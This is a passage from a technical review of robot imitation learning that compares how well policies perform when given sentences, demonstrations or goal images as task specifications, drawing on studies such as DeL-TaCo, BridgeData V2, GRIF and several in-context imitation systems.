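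The commands in this comparison gave nearly the same information, but the policies had different designs. The advantage of video also largely disappeared in simulation, where π0.5 scored 9% and the video-conditioned policies scored between 2% and 13%. The five unseen tasks again involved new objects.

Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDemo*, report newer results on the same simulated tasks, for policies trained on 45 others. Zero-WAM succeeded in 22% of attempts, RoboDemo in 11.5% and the language-conditioned π0.5 in 10%. RoboDemo receives a sentence as well as a human video. On five training tasks, the three policies had succeeded in 68%, 88.5% and 82% of attempts, respectively. π0.5 therefore also lost most of its success on unseen tasks, unlike the language-conditioned policy in BC-Z. Changing the video encoder raised another video-conditioned policy's success rate from 7.5% to 17.5%,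 a larger difference than that between RoboDemo and π0.5.

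## DeL-TaCo: where one demonstration did better than a sentence

In BC-Z, sentences worked far better than human videos. Yu and Mooney found a small difference in the opposite direction with a simulated robot arm. On tasks with new objects, colors and shapes, the arm succeeded 20.8% of the time when given one robot demonstration and 17.1% when given one sentence. With their method, DeL-TaCo, which gives the policy both, the arm succeeded 25.8% of the time. The difference between demonstrations and sentences is small enough to be chance, and it reversed when the researchers changed the encoders. There is better evidence that giving both works better than giving only a sentence.

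### Three hundred pick-and-place tasks

The robot has to put one of three objects into one of two containers. The containers stand in two of the table's four quadrants, and the objects lie at random spots in the other two. Every sentence has the form "put [object] in [container]", so the scores don't measure how the robot would cope with people's own wording. There are 50 ways to identify the object (32 names, 8 colors and 10 shapes) and six ways to identify the container (red, green, front, back, left and right), which makes 300 tasks.

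A script recorded 200 successful demonstrations of each training task and one of each test task. The test demonstration shows the same robot doing the same task, but the containers may be in different positions when the robot attempts the task.

The sentence encoder is a frozen, pretrained language model. The demonstration encoder is a small image network trained from scratch along with the policy. It receives only the first and last frames of the recording, because adding more frames didn't help. These two frames contain almost no information about the arm's path, so the results apply about as much to goal images from a different scene as to demonstrations.

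### A loss that compares instead of copying

BC-Z trains the demonstration's vector to match the sentence's vector. Yu and Mooney object that if this training succeeds, the two vectors are essentially the same, so giving the policy both adds nothing. The demonstration's vector then loses any detail that the sentence leaves out, such as the exact look of an object.

Their contrastive loss is less strict. Each training step takes 16 tasks and compares every demonstration with all 16 sentences. For demonstration i, the loss is

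−log [ exp(d_i · l_i / β) / Σ_j exp(d_i · l_j / β) ]

Here d_i is the demonstration's vector, l_j is the vector of sentence j, and β is a constant set to 0.1 that controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when a demonstration is clearly more similar to its own sentence than to the other 15.

Suppose the similarity is 0.6 for the right sentence and 0.1 for each of the others. The fraction in brackets is then e⁶ / (e⁶ + 15e), or about 0.91, and the loss is about 0.1. BC-Z's loss would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and training would keep pushing the two vectors together until they coincided. The contrastive loss lets them stay apart, so the demonstration's vector can keep details that the sentence omits.

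The choice of loss made a large difference. With both forms of goal, the robot succeeded 25.8% of the time with the contrastive loss, 12.5% with a loss like BC-Z's and 10.0% with neither. Given only a demonstration, the re-implemented BC-Z succeeded 6.7% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the policy trained with the contrastive loss. That gap of 14 points is almost four times the gap between demonstrations and sentences, so with BC-Z's loss, sentences would have done better than demonstrations here too.

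The contrastive loss also means that the demonstration-conditioned robot benefited from sentences during training, although it received none in the test.

### Which differences exceed the noise

The scores below are percent success rates on held-out tasks, with the standard deviation across three training runs. The one-hot oracle is a policy trained directly on the test tasks and given only a task number.

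| Goal given as | New objects, colors and shapes | New colors and shapes only |
|---|---|---|
| Task number (one-hot) | 4.9 ± 1.7 | 8.4 ± 2.3 |
| Sentence | 17.1 ± 2.2 | 25.4 ± 5.7 |
| Demonstration | 20.8 ± 2.4 | 20.0 ± 4.0 |
| Both | 25.8 ± 3.4 | 31.6 ± 5.2 |
| One-hot oracle | 69.3 ± 7.4 | 61.7 ± 14.0 |

With three runs per policy, a difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. Only two differences among the sentence, demonstration and combined policies are that large. The combined policy beat the sentence policy by 8.7 points (3.7 standard errors) in the first test and the demonstration policy by 11.6 points (3.1 standard errors) in the second. Neither test establishes whether a sentence or a demonstration works better alone. The demonstration policy led by 3.7 points (2.0 standard errors) in the first test, and the sentence policy led by 5.4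 points (1.3 standard errors) in the second.

All the scores are also somewhat inflated, because Yu and Mooney evaluated each policy on the test tasks 80 to 90 times during training and averaged the ten best results.

The difference was much clearer when DeL-TaCo replaced both encoders with frozen parts of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. The robot then succeeded 14.4% of the time with sentences, 3.5% with demonstrations and 15.8% with both. The gap between sentences and demonstrations was 10.9 points, or about seven standard errors. The likely reason is that CLIP was trained mostly on real-world images and couldn't distinguish the simulated demonstrations well. The choice of sentence encoder also mattered, since sentences alone scored 15.1% and 9.4% with two other pretrained language models. The encoders therefore affected the results more than the form of the goal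 did.

### How far above chance the robot was

Both sentences and demonstrations probably helped the robot choose, even though the sentence-conditioned robot succeeded only 17.1% of the time. Random choices would succeed 16.7% of the time with perfect control, but the robot's control was far from perfect. The oracle's 69.3% is a rough estimate of how well this kind of policy can handle the objects, and with that level of control, random choices would succeed about 11.6% of the time.

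The robot got little useful information from the sentences. A robot that always chose the right container, guessed the object and had the oracle's level of control would succeed about 23% of the time. The sentence-conditioned robot did worse than that, even though all six container words were familiar. The scores count only complete successes, so we can't tell from them how many failures came from the wrong object, the wrong container or a poor grasp.

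### New identifiers more than new combinations

The 300 tasks form a grid with 50 rows for the object identifiers and six columns for the container identifiers. The first test holds out whole rows. The robot trained on 33 object identifiers, each with all six containers, and was tested on the other 17. This mainly measures vocabulary and recognition. It isn't compositional generalization in the sense used here, because every test task contains an identifier that no training task used. In 48 of the 102 test tasks, the sentence names an object the robot has never handled, while the demonstration shows it.

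The second test is closer to recombination than its description suggests. The robot had trained on all 32 objects by name, in sentences that also gave their color and shape, such as "Put black and white colored, chalice shaped smushed dumbbell in green bin." So the held-out color and shape words had appeared in training, but only within longer descriptions. This is also the test in which sentences did better than demonstrations. That fits the idea that language helps most when the words are familiar, though a difference of 1.3 standard errors is weak evidence.

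Yu and Mooney suggest the change also happened because demonstrations are more ambiguous when the task refers only to a color or shape. For "put the blue object in the left bin", the demonstration might show a blue cup while the robot has a blue toy table in front of it. The robot has to work out that it should match the color rather than the type of object.

### The cup and the red container

The container can be just as ambiguous. When a cup goes into a red container at the front left, the user might have meant "red", "front" or "left". If the red and green containers always stand in opposite corners, they can be arranged in four ways when the robot attempts the task.

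| Red container | Green container | If the user meant "red" | If "front" | If "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front left | Back right | Red | Red | Red |
| Back right | Front left | Red | Green | Green |
| Front right | Back left | Red | Red | Green |
| Back left | Front right | Red | Green | Red |

The three readings agree only in the first layout. In each of the others, the robot's best choice is the container that fits two of the three readings, which is right two times in three. Averaged over the four layouts, it would choose correctly 75% of the time, and one word from the user would raise that to 100%.

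By this calculation, a robot that recognized everything perfectly would lose only a quarter of its successes to ambiguity, so most of the demonstration-conditioned robot's failures must have had other causes.

In a further experiment, both the sentence and the demonstration were incomplete. The table held two identical objects, and the sentence didn't specify which one to take. The demonstration showed which side to take it from but was still ambiguous about the container. The robot succeeded 18.4% of the time with the sentence, 27.5% with the demonstration and 30.5% with both. The demonstration's lead over the sentence is about three standard errors, so demonstrations had a clear advantage when the sentence lacked necessary information.

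### What a sentence was worth in demonstrations

To measure how much the sentence helped, Yu and Mooney gave the demonstration-conditioned policy extra training on the test tasks. Its success rate rose from 20.8% to 23.4% with 10 demonstrations per task, 24.6% with 25, 26.1% with 50 and 32.9% with 100. The policy that received one demonstration and one sentence scored 25.8% without any extra training. Adding a sentence therefore helped about as much as training on 50 demonstrations per task, or roughly 5,000 for all 102 tasks.

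That number is imprecise because the curve is so flat between 10 and 50 demonstrations. If the combined policy's true score were one standard error lower or higher, the sentence would be worth about 15 or 60 demonstrations. The number also measures the value of adding a sentence to a demonstration, not the value of a sentence by itself.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, tested a different way to reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. Their robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and learns from demonstrations which paths its user prefers. A language model uses the accompanying sentence to mark which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter. Training then penalizes the robot if its estimate of a path's value changes when the other numbers change. A method that received the same sentences but skipped this step needed up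 to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

Demonstrations can also clarify sentences. "Stay away" doesn't specify what to avoid, and a path that curves around a laptop might only mean that the user wants the mug near the person. Together they indicate that the laptop is the thing to avoid. When Hwang and colleagues gave a language model the vague instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path for comparison, it recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. However, the demonstrations in this work are training data, and the finished system takes its goal from a sentence.

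### When people teach people

Psychologists have compared showing and telling in human learners, who don't differ in pretraining the way encoders do. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people play a game with objects that varied in color, shape and fill. Each object was worth plus or minus one point, according to a hidden rule. The learner collected objects without seeing their values. The teacher could see the values and helped after each of ten rounds, either by sending messages or by replaying the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learner had to give the value of each of the eight object types.

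In the first experiment, with 416 people, both methods worked well for simple rules such as "blue is good". Language did better than demonstration as the rules became more complex, as with "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Learners who had only seen demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the real one. As with the robot and the cup, what they saw was consistent with several rules.

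In the second experiment, with 568 people, some of the teachers couldn't see the objects' colors, shapes and fills, but could still see where the valuable objects were. Teaching by language became much less effective, because these teachers had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative". Teaching by demonstration was hardly affected. Most teachers collected as many points as possible, which doesn't require knowing the rule. The earlier *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) also found demonstration more robust when teacher and learner perceive different things.

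These results suggest why the robot comparisons disagree. Language is good at conveying a new combination of features if both teacher and learner can connect the words to what they see. The learners in the first experiment already knew "pink" and "hollow", so a new rule needed only a short message. A robot given an unfamiliar object name lacks that connection, and its commands are too simple to benefit much from language's advantage with complex rules.

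The analogy is limited because the human learners had ten rounds of teaching instead of one demonstration, and they were learning rules for sorting objects, which required no physical skill. Sumers and colleagues note that people often teach by demonstration in sports, music and cooking, even though those fields have large specialized vocabularies.

### Newer policies that receive both

In *See Once, Then Act*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built ViVLA, a vision-language-action model that receives a sentence and a video of the task. They trained it on about 893,000 pairs of demonstrations and robot recordings. They then tested the same trained policy on a real robot with either the sentence or the video removed, and measured its success rate over ten trials per task.

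| Goal given as | Two training tasks (%) | Three unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence and human video | 95 | 70 |
| Human video | 95 | 63 |
| Sentence | 90 | 13 |

On the unseen tasks, the video helped far more than the sentence. Adding the sentence to the video produced only two more successes in 30 trials, which could easily be chance. The unseen tasks were stacking blocks, beating a drum and pushing a toy, so they tested new skills more than new pairings of familiar parts. The training may also have favored video. Chen and colleagues left the video out of some training examples, but mainly so that the robot could still do familiar tasks without a video.

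A simulated test came closer to recombination, using ten tasks with the same objects and layout but different goals. With eight of these tasks in training, ViVLA succeeded 62% of the time on the other two, while UniVLA, a language-conditioned model, succeeded 7% of the time. However, the models differ in more than the form of the goal. ViVLA's video also showed the whole new task in a nearly identical scene, so the robot may have needed only to follow the movement in the video.

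*Learning Generalizable Robot Policy with Human Demonstration Video as a Prompt* (2025) reports an even more one-sided result, but the comparison was less fair. On four skills missing from the robot data, such as pressing a button and closing a drawer, the language-conditioned policy never succeeded. It had trained only on the robot data, while the video-conditioned policy had also trained on recordings of people performing those skills.

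For familiar tasks, a demonstration adds less. Ma and colleagues tested variants of RoboDemo with some components removed. On five training tasks, adding a human video to the sentence raised success from 62.0% to 68.5% or 71.5%, depending on how the video entered the network. Adding a way to track the policy's progress raised success further, to 89.5%, a larger gain than the video gave. On five unseen tasks, the full system succeeded 47.5% of the time at folding a box but averaged 2.5% on the other four.

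## Demonstration-conditioned agents designed to recombine skills

BC-Z and DeL-TaCo compress a whole demonstration into one vector that doesn't mark where one step ends and the next begins. Other agents are designed to match a demonstration to steps learned in training. One of the earliest did as well on unseen tasks as on its training tasks, and a 2026 robot policy did better on new combinations when given demonstrations than when given sentences. In almost every case, though, someone first had to demonstrate the whole new combination.

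### One-shot imitation of block towers

In one-shot imitation, an agent receives one demonstration of a task and must then do it from a different starting arrangement. Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used this approach in *One-Shot Imitation Learning* to teach a simulated robot arm to stack lettered blocks. The layout "ab cd", for example, has block A on B and block C on D. In each training step, the network receives one demonstration of a layout and learns to predict the actions in a second demonstration of the same layout. The blocks start in different places in the second demonstration, so repeating the first arm path would fail.

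The researchers used 140 layouts for training and 43 others for testing. Every test layout was new as a whole, but all of them were built by repeating one move, putting a block on top of another. The table shows success rates in percent, along with those of the script that produced the demonstrations.

| Moves needed | Training layouts | Test layouts | Test layouts, final state only | Script on test layouts |
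|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 95.8 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| 5 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 51.9 | 65.9 |
| 6 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 35.9 | 49.4 |
| 7 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 32.0 | 46.5 |
| 8 | None | 18.0 | 20.0 | 29.0 |

New layouts were no harder for the policy than familiar ones, and on tasks of up to six moves it did about as well as the script. Most failures came from mishandling blocks, such as knocking one off the table. On tasks of up to seven moves, the policy built a wrong layout in less than 1% of attempts.

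Giving the policy the full demonstration instead of only the final state raised success by about 14 points on tasks with five or six moves, even though the final state fully specifies the layout. Duan and colleagues suggest that a policy given only the final state has trouble deciding which block to move first. In a simpler test, where the agent had to reach one of ten landmarks, a network given only the final state succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 86% for a similar network given the full demonstration. The full demonstration seems to help only when it contains useful information that the final state lacks.

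Much of this agent's ability to recombine skills was built in. It received the exact position of every block instead of a camera image, and its network applied the same calculation to each block, which made the blocks interchangeable. The agent trained on four-block towers in only one order, but it built towers in all 24 orders with 82% to 95% success.

### Turning a video into a graph of actions

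*Neural Task Graphs* (Huang, Nair and colleagues, 2018) works from video and represents the structure of the task explicitly as a graph. The nodes are actions, and the current state determines which connection to follow. Task graphs normally have a node for each state, but an unseen task always brings new states. Using actions as nodes avoids this problem because there are far fewer actions than states.

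Suppose a video shows someone putting a red ball in a red bin and then a blue ball in a blue bin. The agent uses it in four steps:

1. One network translates the video into a list of actions, which forms a path through the graph.
2. A second network adds connections for other orders that would work, such as starting with the blue ball.
3. During the task, a third network uses the camera image to find the agent's current place in the graph.
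4. A fourth network picks the next action from those the current state allows.

If the scene requires the blue ball to go first, the agent can change the order. In a sorting test that required such changes, it never succeeded without the fourth network.

On unseen layouts of eight blocks, the agent's success rate from video was more than 25% higher than with an earlier method, Neural Task Programming, which requires researchers to break every training demonstration into a hierarchy of subtasks. With only 50 training tasks, however, versions of Neural Task Programming that received block positions did better than the agent. In a simulated home, an agent trained to collect two or four objects could also collect one, three or five, and it outperformed a policy without a graph.

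Huang and colleagues also tried the method on recordings of surgical exercises. After training on knot tying and suturing, the method used one demonstration of needle passing to predict the actions in other recordings of that exercise. It predicted them better than a version without the graph, but the experiment did not test whether it could perform them.

These agents learned from training videos labeled with the correct list of actions, and every action in a new task had to appear somewhere in training. As in DescribeWorld, a network first turns the demonstration into something like words. Here the result is a list of named actions that a user could have typed, and the agent follows that list.

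### Adding and subtracting demonstrations

Devin, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Plan Arithmetic*, found a way to build a goal from several demonstrations without labeling their parts. They represent a task by a "compositional plan vector", and the policy acts on the difference between two such vectors:

π(a | o_t, g(r_0, r_T) − g(o_0, o_t))

Here r_0 and r_T are the first and last states of the demonstration, o_0 and o_t are the agent's first and current states, and g is the encoder. The first vector represents the whole task and the second represents what the agent has done so far, so their difference represents what remains.

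For example, let the vector for taking a red cube out of a box be (1, 0), and the vector for putting a yellow cube in be (0, 1). Real plan vectors are much longer and are learned. A demonstration of both steps has the vector (1, 1). Once the agent has removed the red cube, its progress is (1, 0), and the policy receives (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), the vector for putting the yellow cube in. A user could also obtain (1, 1) by adding the vectors of two separate demonstrations. The sum is the same in either order, so the policy has to determine that the box must be emptied first.

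Training combines behavioral cloning with two other losses. One makes the vectors for the two parts of a recording add up to the vector for the whole, and the other gives similar vectors to two demonstrations of the same task. Devin and colleagues tested the method in a small crafting world with five skills, such as chopping down a tree and building a house. They compared it with TECNets, an earlier method whose goal vector stays fixed throughout the task. The scores are success rates in percent.

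| What the agent received | Plan vectors | TECNets |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of 4 skills | 73 | 49 |
| One demonstration of 8 skills | 40 | 17 |
| One demonstration of 16 skills | 28 | 7 |
| Two added demonstrations of 1 skill each | 76 | 59 |
| Two added demonstrations of 2 skills each | 64 | 43 |
| Two added demonstrations of 4 skills each | 30 | 29 |

The agent could sometimes complete tasks four times as long as the training tasks, which had at most four skills. The results from adding demonstrations together matter more here, because nobody had to demonstrate the whole task. Scores were only about 10 points lower with two demonstrations added together than with one demonstration of the same number of skills, and they varied by up to 10 points between training runs. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the agent succeeded 54% of the time with one demonstration of two skills and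 56% with two demonstrations added together.

Without the loss that makes vectors add up, success with added demonstrations fell to 2% or less. The agent still completed 44% of eight-skill tasks from a single demonstration, so following a long demonstration evidently didn't require vectors that could be added.

Five skills allow only 120 different tasks of two to four skills if order is ignored, and 40,000 pairs of training demonstrations must have covered practically all of them. The shorter sums therefore gave the agent familiar tasks in an unfamiliar way. Only the tasks with eight or more skills were new, because of their length. *Generalizing to New Tasks via One-Shot Compositional Subgoals* (2022) points out that on such tasks, a plan vector's information about distant steps distracts the policy from the current step.

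Addition also joins only complete subtasks. Adding "cup in bowl" to "sponge on tray" produces the goal of doing both, not of putting the cup on the tray. Producing that second goal would take something like "cup in bowl" minus "sponge in bowl" plus "sponge on tray", similar to the arithmetic Riveland and Pouget used on their task codes. Devin and colleagues tested only sums of whole demonstrations.

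### Robot policies with demonstrations as prompts

Recent systems mostly leave out the graphs and the arithmetic. In-context imitation learning includes recordings in the policy's input, much as a prompt includes examples for a language model, without changing the policy's weights. During training, the policy has to learn how to find the relevant part of a recording.

*In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes ICRT, a policy for a real robot that was pretrained on about 2,000 recordings from the larger DROID dataset and then trained on 1,098 recordings of 29 tasks. The paper defines a new task as a familiar movement with an unseen object, but half of its 12 test tasks used objects from training. On those six, which are closer to recombination, ICRT averaged 78%, a policy that received a goal image averaged 22%, and OpenVLA, a language-conditioned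 model, scored 0%. ICRT did about as well on the six tasks with unseen objects, averaging 80%.

OpenVLA is a different model from ICRT, so the comparison between them is not matched. OpenVLA often moved toward the right object and then failed to grasp it, so language may not have been the main problem. ICRT also depended heavily on its training data. It scored zero when trained only on DROID recordings, probably because many of those scenes allow only one task and the policy could ignore the prompt.

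*Instant Policy* (Vosylius and Johns, 2024) avoided this problem by generating about 700,000 training recordings in which a simulated gripper visits random points on or near objects. The policy can't memorize tasks that rarely repeat, so it has to use the demonstration. With two demonstrations per task, it succeeded 71% of the time on 24 simulated tasks that were not in its training data. After further training on real recordings, it succeeded 89% of the time on 16 real tasks. Most of these tests changed only the positions of the demonstrated objects. On objects with new shapes, it succeeded 40% of the time with one demonstration and 90% with four demonstrations on different objects. Success collapsed when the policy received only the final point of each demonstration.

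Instant Policy has a lot of built-in structure. It takes as input 3D points that another program has already separated from the background, and its network explicitly represents the gripper's position relative to each object.

In *RICL* (2025), Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues added demonstrations to a language-conditioned model. The robot receives an instruction and can use 20 demonstrations of the task. At each step, it retrieves the four recorded moments whose camera images are most similar to its current view. On eight tasks with new objects, movements or scenes, the success rate rose from 2.5% to 31.25%. The improved model had also trained on 400 extra recordings from the same type of robot, which may explain part of the gain.

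RICL also has an explicit copying mechanism. Its prediction gives a weight of e^(−λd) to the action from the closest recorded moment, where d is the distance between the robot's current image and the recorded one, and λ is a constant. If the images match exactly, the robot repeats the recorded action. But copying alone did badly when Sridhar and colleagues tested it on three of the simpler tasks.

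With a larger collection of recordings, the retrieved pieces can come from different tasks. In *When Does Retrieval Help?*, Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026) gave 20 demonstrations of each task in a simulated benchmark to a version of RICL. Only 52% of the moments it retrieved came from the task it was attempting. In one successful attempt to put milk in a basket, it first relied on recordings of soup and tomato sauce going into the basket. This looks like recombination, although the collection also included demonstrations of the milk task.

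General-purpose AI models can now use demonstrations without robot training. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes RoboScript, an agent that receives one demonstration per task and rehearses before the test. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it succeeded 83.4% of the time on 50 tasks, compared with 61.7% for the best policy trained on 50 demonstrations per task. RoboScript's lead came almost entirely from scenes with randomized conditions, so the result shows that it handles new surroundings well, but not that it recombines skills.

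*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) describes GPT-Policy, a system that accepts human videos, robot recordings and goal images. It succeeded more often and needed fewer decisions when given relevant examples. Because it accepts all three kinds of input, it would be well suited to a matched comparison of them on held-out combinations of skills.

### A direct comparison on held-out combinations

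*What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favor of demonstrations. In its simulated benchmark of 174 tasks, a robot has to pick up one of two identical bowls and put it in one of nine places. The benchmark holds out 10 pairings of a pickup location with a destination, but each location appears in other training tasks. A second benchmark holds out 10 two-step sequences, such as turning on a stove and then moving a bowl, whose individual steps appear in training.

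The policies for demonstrations, sentences and goal images used the same network to generate actions. On the held-out pairings, success was 13.2% higher with one robot demonstration than with a sentence, and it was up to 20.8% higher on the held-out sequences. The demonstration showed the same task in a different arrangement of the scene. As the robot worked, the network's attention moved through the demonstration to the part that matched the robot's progress.

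The advantage of demonstrations over language may depend on pretraining. π0.5, the vision-language-action model that did poorly with captions in *The Imitator Game*, performed about as well here as the demonstration-conditioned policy. The comparison isn't matched, but it suggests that a language instruction can be enough when the policy has learned from much more data.

Demonstrations also did worse than sentences when training included few tasks. Patel and colleagues trained a real robot to fold laundry in three ways, then tested each fold 25 times with sentences and 25 times with demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 74 of 75 attempts with sentences and 59 of 75 with demonstrations. In 12 of the 16 failures with demonstrations, at least one arm started the wrong fold. A policy can easily learn to tell three sentences apart, but three tasks give it little practice at working out a goal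 from a demonstration. In a separate drawing test, adding more training tasks helped more than adding more demonstrations of each task.

Liang, He and colleagues (2026) also held out combinations in *JEDI*. Their robot had to put away pairs of objects it had not trained on together, in the order shown by the demonstration. This tests the information that plan vectors lose. Their method compresses each demonstration into a few vectors that help predict the next important moment of a new attempt. Training also requires the prediction to get worse when the researchers substitute the wrong demonstration, so the network can't ignore the demonstration. When the researchers changed the goal shown in the demonstration, the policy followed the change 40.8 percentage points more often than one trained only to predict actions.

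### What a demonstration of a new combination gives away

The systems differ in what was new at test time and in how much the user had to demonstrate.

| System | What was new | Demonstration of the whole task needed? | Language condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot block stacking | Layouts of familiar blocks | Yes | None |
| Neural Task Graphs | Sequences of familiar actions | Yes | None |
| Plan vectors | Longer sequences and added demonstrations | Not when adding | None |
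| ICRT | Tasks with familiar movements, half with new objects | Yes | A different model |
| Instant Policy | Tasks and positions, and some object shapes | Yes | Informal examples only |
| RICL | Objects, movements and scenes | Yes, 20 of them | Instruction with and without demonstrations |
| Behavior prompting | Pairings of locations and two-step sequences | Yes | Matched |
| JEDI | Pairs of objects | Yes | Combined with demonstrations |

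In the behavior-prompting test, the recording shows the robot taking the correct bowl to the correct place. The person who made the recording has already combined the bowl and the place, so the policy only has to recognize them in a new scene and adjust its movements. A policy given a sentence instead has to produce a sequence of movements it has never seen, so its lower score doesn't mean it is worse at combining skills.

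*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) tests the language version on a real robot. The robot was trained on recordings of four colored cubes, each being placed on the plate of its own color. It was then told to make the 12 pairings that nobody had demonstrated, such as putting the blue cube on the green plate.

Recognizing a combination can still be difficult. *ICLR* (2026), a paper on in-context imitation, notes that the same actions can fit several goals in a cluttered scene, as with the cup and the red container. An agent that infers the goal and achieves it in a new layout does more than replay the demonstration. *Beyond Mimicry* (2026) nevertheless argues that current imitation methods capture the surface of a demonstration but miss the rules for combining its parts.

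Requiring a complete demonstration also removes much of the practical benefit of recombination, which is supposed to save the work of recording a demonstration for each new task. One recording may work for every layout of a task, but each new task still needs its own recording.

A stricter test would give an agent demonstrations of a cup going into a bowl and a sponge going onto a tray, and then ask it to put the cup on the tray. The two demonstrations alone don't tell the agent which object and destination to use, so the user would have to specify them another way, probably most easily with a sentence.

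## The same robot given sentences or goal images

Some robot policies accept either a sentence or a goal image, so researchers can vary only the form of the goal. One policy succeeded 25% more often with goal images, while a simulated robot arm did about 30% better with sentences. The most useful evidence on multi-step tasks comes from a 2025 project in which policies did somewhat better with goal images on single steps and better with sentences on some longer tasks. The training method affected success rates there much more than the form of the goal did.

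In nearly all these tests, the goal image shows the robot's own table after a person has arranged it, so the person has already combined the parts.

### Three comparisons that disagree

In *Octo*, Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on about 800,000 recordings from 25 datasets. During training, they randomly hid either the sentence or the goal image, so the same network learned to work from either one. On tasks with a WidowX, a small, inexpensive robot arm, they report a 25% higher success rate with goal images than with sentences.

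They suggest two reasons for the gap: a goal image contains more information about how to do the task, and only 56% of the training data had sentences. If the second reason is the main one, the gap comes from the training data and is weak evidence about goal images themselves. The tasks came from the training data, with changes to things like object positions and lighting, so the result doesn't measure generalization to new combinations.

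The paper gives no task-by-task results for the 25% figure, but it does for a smaller version of Octo, which succeeded 80% and 90% of the time on two tasks given as sentences, and 70% and 90% on two other tasks given as goal images. When Ghosh and colleagues trained that version on 11 datasets instead of 25, it averaged 80% on the sentence tasks but only 40% on the image tasks. This isn't a fair comparison of the two forms, because the tasks differed and the image tasks used objects missing from the WidowX data. But the results suggest that the choice of training data can change which form looks better.

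*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) reports the result in favor of sentences. Its method, LOReL, trains a network to classify whether the change from a starting image to a later image fulfills a sentence. The robot predicts the images that many possible action sequences would lead to and picks the sequence that the network scores highest. With goal images, the robot planned in the same way but scored each predicted image by its similarity to the goal image.

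The six tasks involved a drawer, a faucet and two mugs. LOReL succeeded 56% of the time, about 30% better than when the robot was scored on similarity to a goal image, using a measure designed to match human perception. When the score was the plain pixel difference from that image, the robot did no better than with random actions. It moved its arm to the position shown in the image and ignored the objects, a clear case of an image over-specifying the goal.

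That comparison isn't matched either, because the sentence score came from a network trained on 50,000 labeled attempts in the same simulated scene, while neither image score was trained for these tasks. A network trained to detect whether two images show the same completed task might have ignored the arm. All six tasks also appeared in the training data.

Walke, Black and colleagues (2023) make a closer comparison in *BridgeData V2*. Their dataset has about 60,000 recordings from the same type of arm that Ghosh and colleagues used, and each scene allows many tasks, so the robot can't infer its goal from the scene. They trained one policy on goal images and another on sentences, both by plain behavioral cloning with the same type of image network. They also trained RT-1, a larger language-conditioned policy that gets sharper images and several past frames. The scores are average success rates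 in percent, with ten trials per task.

| Tasks | Goal images, plain cloning | Sentences, plain cloning | Sentences, RT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 training tasks | 49 | 23 | 49 |
| 3 tasks with familiar objects in new surroundings | 70 | 17 | 83 |
| 3 tasks with unfamiliar objects | 50 | 0 | 17 |

With plain cloning, the robot did much better with goal images than with sentences on every group of tasks. RT-1 closed that gap for familiar objects but not for new ones. Walke and colleagues explain that the training data never connected the new objects' names to anything the robot had seen, a problem that goal images avoid.

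Vocabulary can't explain the whole gap, though. The plain language-conditioned policy always failed to put corn in a pot, a training task on which the image-conditioned policy succeeded 90% of the time. Sentences worked better than images for turning a pot upright, with 40% success against 10%, probably because the pot's orientation is hard to see in a picture.

### Matching a sentence to a change

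GRIF, the method in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, lets a robot learn mostly from goal images and then follow instructions given in words. Only about 7,000 of its 54,000 training recordings were paired with sentences.

Earlier methods gave a sentence and its goal image similar vectors. GRIF instead matches the sentence to the change between the starting image and the goal image. For the instruction "move the metal pan to the left", the goal image shows a pan on a table among other objects. A network must compare it with the starting image to find out that the pan moved, and in which direction.

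Training has two stages:

1. On the labeled recordings, a contrastive loss matches each sentence to its own pair of images. Half of each batch comes from recordings stored in order, which tend to share a scene, so the network can't succeed just by noting which objects are on the table. The first video encoder in BC-Z had made that mistake.
2. The policy then learns by behavioral cloning from all 54,000 recordings. Unlabeled recordings use the vector for the pair of images, and labeled ones can also use the vector for the sentence.

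Both encoders start from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. CLIP takes one image at a time, so the researchers duplicated its first layer to accept two and halved the weights to keep the output at its usual scale.

On 15 instructions that weren't in the training data, GRIF succeeded about 81% of the time. A version of BC-Z adapted to goal images averaged 45%, and a policy trained only on the labeled recordings never succeeded. On the eight tasks used to test GRIF's components, success fell from 74% to 41% when the image vector came from the goal image alone, without the starting image, and to 8% without CLIP. The paper's text describes the goal-image-only version as failing almost completely, which doesn't match the 41%.

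These tests show that a robot can learn how to move from recordings without sentences and then follow instructions. When the researchers removed those recordings, the robot still tended to understand what to do but handled objects worse. All the tests gave the goals as sentences, so they can't show which form of goal works better.

### Linking the present to the future

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Representation Alignment*, extended this approach to tasks that join several familiar steps. The method, TRA for short, has three encoders: φ for the current state, ψ for a future state or goal image, and ξ for a sentence. A single policy accepts either kind of goal vector. Training minimizes the sum of four terms:

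−log π(a | s, ξ(ℓ)) − log π(a | s, ψ(s⁺)) + N(φ(s), ψ(s⁺)) + N(ψ(g), ξ(ℓ))

Here s is the current state, a is the recorded action and ℓ is the sentence for the recording. s⁺ is a later state in the same recording, and g is the recording's last frame. N is a contrastive loss like the one in DeL-TaCo, which is low when matching vectors are more similar than mismatched ones.

The first two terms are ordinary behavioral cloning, one with the sentence as the goal and the other with the later state. The fourth term matches each sentence to the image of its result, so that the policy can handle both in the same way.

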